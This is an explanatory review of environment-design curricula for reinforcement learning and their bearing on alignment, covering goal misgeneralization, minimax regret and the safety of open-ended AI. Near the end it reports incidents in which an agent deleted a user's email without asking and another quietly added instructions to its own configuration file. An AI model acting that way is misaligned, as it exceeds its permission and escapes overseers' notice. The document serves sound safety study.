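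The paper's new estimate, Maximised Negative Advantage, identifies moments when the student does worse than it could have. It is the best return that seemed available from a given point in an attempt, based on the rewards collected and the student's predictions, minus an estimate of what the student went on to achieve. Levels the student has never solved score 0. With this estimate, PLR went from one of the worst methods in the key mazes to the best of the existing methods.

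A new generator, DEGen, did better still. Unlike PAIRED's adversary, DEGen builds each part of the maze just before the student sees it and gets rewards as the student moves. When the researchers enlarged the training mazes from 13 × 13 to 17 × 17 and 21 × 21, all the methods they compared did worse. But DEGen's advantage over PLR and ACCEL grew, even though PLR and ACCEL both used the new estimate. This fits what Jiang and colleagues expected of random search. However, DEGen took about four times as long to train, and the largest maze had only 441 tiles.

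*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) also improved the estimates, but it was again tested on small benchmarks, namely mazes and the two-legged walker. It added a measure of how badly a learned model predicts what will happen next in a level, and it gave priority to levels that seemed to help the student on other levels. After the same number of updates, its agents' average success on unseen mazes was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, using 6% more computing time.

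### Larger worlds

The best counterexample to the toy-scale criticism is DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, which Jakob Bauer and colleagues described in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023). They trained it in XLand, a simulated 3D world with varying terrain, objects and rules, and it could work out unfamiliar tasks over a few attempts, about as quickly as people did. Training it with automatic curricula, including one adapted from PLR, worked better than drawing tasks uniformly at random. Parker-Holder and Rocktäschel were co-authors, but Dennis was not. Level selection can therefore help at a much larger scale, although the agent also relied on a large network with a long memory. XLand is not public, so outside groups have worked with a simplified grid version, where SFL beat both PLR and domain randomization.

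*Kinetix* (Matthews, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) gives outside researchers a richer world to test in. It is a 2D physics simulator in which the goal is always to make a green shape touch a blue one without touching a red one. The agent controls motors and thrusters, and the tasks range from walking robots to pinball. The researchers trained agents on random levels selected by SFL and tested them on 74 hand-made ones. The agents solved most of the small test levels and some of the medium ones without further training. On the largest levels, progress was slow and uneven, possibly because more of the random levels were impossible.

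In preliminary runs in Kinetix, the regret-based curricula PLR and ACCEL did no better than random levels. Two later papers, both co-authored by Dennis, suggest that part of the problem was how the student learned, which would make the result weaker evidence that regret-based curricula fail outside mazes.

Most of these experiments train the student with PPO, an algorithm that alternates between collecting attempts and updating the network. *Preventing Learning Stagnation in PPO by Scaling to 1 Million Parallel Environments* (Beukman, Khetarpal and colleagues, 2026) found that learning can stall because each update changes the policy too much relative to the noise in the data, so the policy jumps around a good solution without settling on it. Running more copies of the environment at once gives each update more data. In Kinetix, training with standard settings stalled before ten billion steps,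 while training with over a million parallel copies kept improving up to one trillion. The improvement came from steadier learning and far more experience, so it is not evidence for a better teacher.

In the second paper, *Training Stability Under Adaptive Curricula*, Obando-Ceron, Mayor and colleagues (2026) examined the student's network during training. This time, PLR earned higher returns than domain randomization in Kinetix. On the largest levels, however, it kept prioritizing levels with low learnability that the student rarely solved. Meanwhile, the network's weights kept growing, and its predictions ranked good outcomes above bad ones less reliably. PLR uses those predictions to choose levels, so if the student's network deteriorates, its curriculum can get worse too.

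Capping the weights and changing how the network learned to predict returns helped PLR, ACCEL, SFL and domain randomization without any change to the rules for choosing levels. Some failures attributed to the curriculum in earlier comparisons may therefore have come from the learner. The evidence comes from one simulator and one training algorithm, and it does not show that regret is a better guide than learnability.

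World models such as Genie 1 and 2, which Dennis worked on, learn their worlds from video, so they could remove the need for a hand-built simulator. A teacher could in principle use such a model to create any level. The DEGen paper proposes this for future work, but its experiments use ordinary mazes. *Imagined Autocurricula* (2025), by Ahmet Güzel and colleagues, came closer by applying prioritized level replay to experience generated by a learned world model.

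DeepMind announced Genie 3 in August 2025 and has since reported that the agent described in *SIMA 2* (Adrian Bolton and colleagues, 2025) improved by practising in Genie 3 worlds. A Gemini model set the tasks and scored the attempts, which supplied the rewards that a video-generating model lacks. The result shows that an agent can learn in generated worlds, but it is little evidence for or against UED's central claim, because the system did not choose worlds by regret.

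### Levels written by language models

A language model can also write a level as a program, which allows a far wider range of levels than a grid of walls does. Much of this work cites PAIRED without using regret, and so does some work on conventional simulators. For example, *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) kept the 2020 formalism and a trained teacher, but rewarded the teacher for the student's progress on a fixed set of evaluation levels.

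*Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* uses learnability and tests its method in Craftax, a survival game in which players must gather resources and make tools before they can explore deeper floors. A language model receives information about how well the agent is doing and writes Python code that changes the starting conditions, rules and goals. For example, it might first give the agent a workbench and useful supplies, then take them away once the agent can make iron armour.

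After two billion steps, agents trained this way averaged a return of 48.55 on unseen worlds, against 41.59 for the best baseline. They defeated two late-game enemies in 15% and 11% of attempts, while every baseline scored 0%. The best baseline used no curriculum, so the earlier UED methods did no better than ordinary training. But those methods could choose only among random maps, while the language model could also change the rules and the agent's starting supplies.

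Feedback from the student agent mattered a great deal. When the language model wrote levels without seeing the agent's results or an earlier level to build on, the average return fell to 41.12, about the same as with no curriculum, so generating varied levels was not enough by itself.

Language models can also be the students. In *DÉJÀQ*, Röpke, Coward and colleagues (2026) had a 7-billion-parameter model rewrite maths problems while it trained on them, and kept those with high learnability. Some rewrites changed only the story around a problem, while others added irrelevant details or altered the mathematics. On a test of school-level problems similar to the training set, accuracy rose from 88.0% to 94.1%, whereas training on problems drawn at random lowered accuracy to 85.4%. On MATH-500, a harder and less similar test, the method's gain from 68.0% to 69.6% was well within the margin of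 error.

With this approach, unlike with mazes, the answer key can be wrong. A separate model judged 44% of the problems invalid when the untrained model did all three kinds of rewriting, and 37% when the trained model did. After training, problems with high learnability were more likely to be invalid than the rest. Röpke and colleagues suspect the model was running out of new, correct problems that were still hard enough for it. Selecting for learnability had helped to filter out errors at the start, but it then concentrated them.

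*SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses regret directly. Natasha Jaques, joint first author of the PAIRED paper, is a joint last author. One language model both designs environments and learns to solve them. For each environment, it writes a program and a hint that must not give away the exact answer. It then attempts the task 16 times with the hint and 16 times without. The difference between the two average rewards estimates regret, so the model with the hint takes the place of PAIRED's antagonist. In one task, the average reward was 0.30 without the hint and 0.65 with it, an estimated regret of 0.35.

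With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE raised the average score on eight maths, science, coding and reasoning benchmarks from 50.2 to 58.3. The best method using a fixed set of environments reached 53.0, as did training on environments written in advance by GPT-5.5, a stronger model. Adapting the environments to the student appears to have helped more than having a stronger model write them, although SPADE also kept a memory of past environments that the GPT-5.5 version lacked.

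It is less clear how much of this gain came from regret, which makes up only 40% of the designer's reward. The other 60% is a difficulty target, given for environments that the student solves about 40% to 60% of the time, which is close to selecting for learnability. Liu and colleagues compared the combined reward, which scored 58.3, with one that measured how far the student's success departed from its recent average, which scored 55.9. That comparison does not separate the two parts of the combined reward, so the difficulty target may account for much of the advantage.

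## What the choice of training environments can do for alignment

In the 2020 paper's impact statement, Dennis and colleagues also gave a safety reason for generating levels automatically. They wrote that many of the risks of AI come from a system acting unexpectedly in a situation its designer had not considered. They hoped that a teacher that keeps looking for difficult levels would find such situations before deployment, but the paper's experiments did not test this. They also acknowledged that more capable agents could do harm, for example by improving automated weapons.

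An agent can fail in an unfamiliar situation through incompetence, like the one that could not cross Four Rooms. It can also competently pursue an unintended goal, which researchers call goal misgeneralization. This can be more dangerous, because the agent applies all its skill to the wrong goal. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines whether a regret-maximizing teacher can prevent goal misgeneralization. Karim Abdel Sadek and Matthew Farrugia-Roberts were joint first authors, and Dennis was the last of the seven authors.

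### How a mouse learns the wrong goal

In the paper's main example, a mouse in a maze earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese. In almost every training maze, the cheese is in the top-left corner. A mouse that has learned to go to the corner therefore earns nearly as much as one that has learned to go to the cheese. The true goal is to reach the cheese, and reaching the corner is a proxy goal that is not rewarded directly.

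A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for the true goal. In a maze with the cheese in the corner, for example, the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is distinguishing if some policy that is optimal for the proxy goal falls short on the true goal by more than a chosen amount C. Only distinguishing levels can teach the mouse to prefer the cheese. They make up a share α of the levels in training and a share β after deployment. The danger arises when α is close to 0 and β is close to 1.

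Domain randomization aims for the highest average return over a fixed distribution of levels, but in practice training stops a little short of the maximum. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1, the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of levels (α = 1%), and training stops within 0.02 of the best possible average. A mouse that always heads for the corner loses nothing on 99% of the levels and at most 1 on the rest. Its average loss is therefore at most 0.01, so training can stop without correcting this behavior. If the cheese is outside the corner in 90% of the mazes after deployment, and the mouse loses 0.8 in each of them, its average loss rises to 0.72.

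Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved the general version. If α is no larger than the margin by which training may fall short, at least one policy passes training and then pursues the proxy goal perfectly after deployment, losing more than βC on the true goal. The theorem shows only that this can happen. It does not model how easily a neural network learns each goal, which also affects which one it learns.

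A regret-maximizing teacher is not constrained by α. The corner-seeking mouse has no regret when the cheese is in the corner and a regret of 0.8 when it is elsewhere, so the teacher trains it on the mazes where it fails. The paper's theorem about regret implies that a policy whose worst-case regret is within 0.02 of the minimum also earns an average return within 0.02 of the best possible, on any mixture of the levels available to the teacher. This holds because the mouse can see the whole maze, so some policy is optimal on every level and the smallest possible worst-case regret is 0. A policy within 0.02 of that has a regret of at most 0.02 on every level, and therefore on average.

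An imperfect teacher weakens the guarantee by as much as it falls short of finding the highest-regret levels. If it finds levels whose average regret is within 0.3 of the highest available, the margin grows from 0.02 to 0.32.

The comparison slightly favors regret, because ordinary training can get within 0.02 of the best average, while getting within 0.02 of the best on the single worst level, out of an enormous number, is far more demanding. The researchers also proved the converse, that any policy within 0.02 of the best on every possible mixture of levels must be within 0.02 of minimax regret. The guarantee therefore comes close to restating the requirement that the agent do well everywhere. The theorem shows that this requirement is enough even when distinguishing levels are very rare, but experiments have to show whether a real teacher can meet it.

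### Tests in three grid worlds

The researchers built three worlds from 13 × 13 mazes and varied α, the share of training levels that were distinguishing levels, from one in 100,000 to one in ten. They also trained some agents without any distinguishing levels and others only on distinguishing levels. They tested the agents on 256 distinguishing levels. The last column of the table gives the value of α at which domain randomization began to produce the intended behaviour.

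| World | True goal | Proxy goal | α needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the Corner | Reach the cheese | Reach the top-left corner | About 10% |
| Cheese on a Dish | Reach the cheese | Reach the dish | About 1% |
| Keys and Chests | Open chests | Collect keys as well as open chests | About 10% |

In Cheese on a Dish, the cheese usually sits on the dish, but the two are apart in distinguishing levels. The researchers encoded the dish's position six times in the agent's input and the cheese's position once, which made the wrong goal easier to learn. In Keys and Chests, opening a chest uses up one key. Most training levels have 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. Distinguishing levels have 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that still collects every key wastes time.

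Agents trained by domain randomization with too few distinguishing levels still did well on ordinary levels. On distinguishing levels, they skillfully pursued the wrong goal, going to the corner or the dish, or carrying more keys than they could use.

The researchers compared these agents with ones trained by robust PLR and ACCEL, the replay and editing methods. Each method used either exact regret or an estimate. For exact regret, a program calculated the best possible return on every level, which in Keys and Chests meant comparing 21,600 orders of collecting items. The estimate was similar to MaxMC, but compared the student's best past return on a level with its current average return there rather than with its predictions.

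In Cheese in the Corner, every combination of method and regret measure produced the intended behaviour at an α of 1%, while domain randomization failed. ACCEL with exact regret produced it in all three worlds at every positive α tested, the lowest being one distinguishing level in 100,000. The regret-based runs took about twice as long as domain randomization because the student also had to play levels only to score them. The extra training time is unlikely to explain the whole gap, since much longer training made domain randomization only slightly more robust in the one world where the researchers tried it.

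Developers rarely have exact regret, so the result for exact regret shows only what a better estimate could achieve. With estimated regret, ACCEL did worse than domain randomization in Keys and Chests. Chests are scarce in the distinguishing levels, so a student rarely opens them quickly by luck. Its best return stays low, which makes the regret look small. This harmed ACCEL's performance more than robust PLR's, apparently because ACCEL also made edited copies of the levels that the estimate wrongly favoured.

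ACCEL's edits in these experiments could copy a distinguishing level but could not turn an ordinary level into one. When the researchers allowed edits that moved the cheese anywhere, ACCEL produced the intended behaviour even at an α of 0. A teacher that can create distinguishing levels therefore does not have to wait for one to appear. PAIRED's adversary can also create them because it places the goal itself, but the researchers did not test PAIRED.

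### What the guarantee assumes

The developer does not need to know the proxy goal or which levels would expose it, but the teacher must be able to generate such levels. If the developer had fixed the cheese in the corner, no teacher could have moved it, and the corner-seeking mouse would have had no regret on any level. This limits the hope in the 2020 impact statement, because a teacher can find situations the designer never thought of, but only those that the designer's free parameters can produce.

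Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned world models, including Genie, now make a very wide range of situations available. For cases where every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, they suggest other methods, such as having the agent ask an expert for help when its surroundings are unfamiliar.

The guarantee also depends on the reward being correct on the distinguishing levels. This is a strong assumption, because developers tend to write reward functions with ordinary cases in mind. Suppose a bug rewards the mouse for reaching the corner in a few odd mazes. A mouse that correctly goes for the cheese then has high regret in those mazes, and the teacher will concentrate on them until the mouse learns the wrong behaviour. Röpke and colleagues saw something similar when they selected maths problems for learnability and the selection came to favour problems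 with wrong answers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues leave uncertain rewards to future work.

The basic theorem also assumes that the agent can observe which level it is on. In the experiments, the agent saw the entire maze, while PAIRED's agents saw only a small part of it. Without full information, some regret may be impossible to remove. The margin then grows by the difference between the lowest worst-case regret any policy can achieve and the lowest average regret achievable on the deployment levels. In the T-maze example from Beukman and colleagues, the lowest worst-case regret is 1. If the agent is deployed in ordinary mazes where some policy has no regret, the difference is also 1. The agent can lose at most 0.9 in those mazes, so the theorem guarantees nothing. The paper suggests that the refinement by Beukman and colleagues could fix this.

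A method that makes agents more capable in new situations without correcting their goals could make outcomes worse, since the agents would pursue the wrong goals more effectively. This concern applies to environment design, which researchers had promoted mainly as a way to train agents faster and make their skills more robust. Abdel Sadek and colleagues raise the concern, citing Ngo and colleagues, but argue that more capable AI should also make better teachers, which will find rare high-regret situations more reliably. That may be true if estimates of regret also improve. In Keys and Chests, the more flexible teacher did worse than the simpler one when both relied on a poor estimate.

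### Systems that generate their own tasks

In all these experiments, a person fixed the reward and the range of possible levels. Dennis's more recent work concerns systems that would keep going beyond any range fixed in advance. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024) proposes a definition of such systems. Edward Hughes and Dennis were joint first authors, and all eight authors worked at Google DeepMind.

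By their definition, a system is open-ended for a given observer if the things it produces, called artifacts, are both novel and learnable. Artifacts can be anything from aircraft designs to the successive policies of an agent in training. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the artifacts up to time t. The two conditions are:

- Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T with E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]. An observer who stops learning at time t will always meet something harder to predict later on.
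- Learnability: for all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]. Seeing more of the history always makes a future artifact easier to predict.

A television showing random static fails the novelty condition, because nothing new appears once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. A television that keeps switching to unrelated random channels fails the learnability condition, because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one. Open-endedness also depends on the observer. A series of aircraft designs could be open-ended for an engineering student but not for a mouse, which cannot learn from them.

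Hughes and colleagues argued that any artificial superhuman intelligence, which would outperform every human at a wide range of tasks, must be open-ended because it has to keep discovering things that people have not. They saw environment design as one way to supply the tasks. Their example was DeepMind's Adaptive Agent, whose curriculum kept producing new abilities for about a month of training before the range of tasks and the size of the network limited further novelty. They did not count the language models of 2024 as open-ended, because those models learned from fixed datasets, a reason that applies less to later systems such as SPADE.

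The paper's safety section begins with the risk that an open-ended system acts on a misgeneralized goal or finds loopholes in its instructions, which becomes more serious once it acts in the real world. People also have to understand what the system produces well enough to oversee it. Under the paper's definition, a system is no longer open-ended for human observers if its artifacts become too complex for them to learn from, so keeping people informed is part of making the system work at all.

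This argument is weaker than it looks, because the definition is only about prediction. A system that designed ever more dangerous viruses would meet both conditions if studying the earlier viruses made each new one easier to predict. The definition does not mention harm, and someone who can predict a system may not be able to steer it. The paper treats steering as a separate, unsolved problem. Open-ended systems often have no clear objective for a developer to adjust, and nobody knows how to direct one towards a goal without making it less open-ended.

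The theorem about regret does not solve this problem either. It covers any change in the mixture of levels, but only if the set of levels and the reward stay fixed. An open-ended system may produce levels outside that set, and if it also writes its own rewards, nothing guarantees that they match what the developer wanted.

### Control, creativity and what should come first

In *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) had described the tension between creativity and control four years earlier. They distinguished between what the designer wants, what the search process rewards, and what the resulting agents pursue. In the mouse example, the designer wants a mouse that finds cheese, the process rewards reaching the cheese in the training mazes, and the mouse pursues the corner.

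They expected larger gaps in open-ended search, where the reward is often only a guess about what might eventually lead to something valuable. Evolution rewarded survival and reproduction, yet it produced humans, who use birth control. They illustrated the dilemma by comparing two societies trying to invent the same technology. One lets scientists study and share anything, including discoveries that help people build weapons. In the other, a central agency decides what scientists may work on, and that society probably makes much less progress.

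Ecoffet and colleagues also suggested that it may sometimes be desirable for agents to outgrow the incentives that shaped them. Much of what people value, such as art and justice, came from humans doing more than reproducing. But that is the judgement of humans, the agents that evolution produced. The developer of an open-ended system produces agents as evolution produced humans, and has no assurance that people will share the values those agents arrive at.

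Rohin Shah, who summarized the paper in *Alignment Newsletter* #115, expected open-ended search to need much the same safety work as ordinary deep reinforcement learning, but expected that work to be harder. He was most interested in how an environment's properties shape the agents trained in it, and asked, for example, what kind of environment would make agents risk-averse. The mouse experiments partly answer this kind of question by measuring how often two goals must call for different behavior in training before an agent learns the right one.

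Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) were more pessimistic in *Safety is Essential for Responsible Open-Ended Systems*. They adopted the definition of open-endedness by Hughes and Dennis's team and argued that its novelty condition creates danger. Under that condition, the system will later produce something harder to predict from what an overseer knows today, so a safety test passed today may not cover it. They also argued that developers cannot maximize speed, novelty and safety together.

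The inference from novelty to danger needs more support. Hughes and colleagues give AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, as an example of an open-ended system. Its moves surprised experts, but it could only place stones on a board. The novelty condition also describes an overseer who has stopped learning, whereas under the learnability condition, one who keeps watching will predict better. Together, the conditions support continuous monitoring over a single test before release, and Sheth and colleagues themselves recommend continuous monitoring.

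The claim that open-ended systems have no fixed objective applies less well to most of the environment design experiments, in which the levels change but the reward function stays the same. The fixed reward function gives the developer a means of control that a purely novelty-seeking system lacks.

The revised version, *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (2026), adds incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that people run on their own accounts. In one, the agent began deleting a user's email because its memory system had discarded an instruction to ask first. That failure was serious but had little to do with novelty. In another incident, closer to the paper's concern, an agent set up a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks.

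The revised paper is less clear about what developers should do. Its position statement calls for dealing with the risks before further development, but its reply to critics opposes broad constraints on development. It is firmer about deployment, calling for safety analysis first and audits of sufficiently capable systems.

Hughes and colleagues wanted researchers to pursue safety and open-endedness together, because the right safeguards may depend on how a system is built. They called solving the safety problems a minimum requirement for any open-ended system worth building. They agree with Sheth and colleagues on much of the research agenda, including better human oversight and safeguards that adapt as the system changes. The two groups differ mainly in emphasis, since Hughes and colleagues present open-endedness as necessary for progress, while Sheth and colleagues present it first as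 a source of risk.

According to his MATS profile, Dennis currently aims to make open-ended systems safe and controllable, using methods compatible with the large-scale systems that drive AI discovery. The profile lists decision theory, game theory and the study of problem specification as the foundations for this work.
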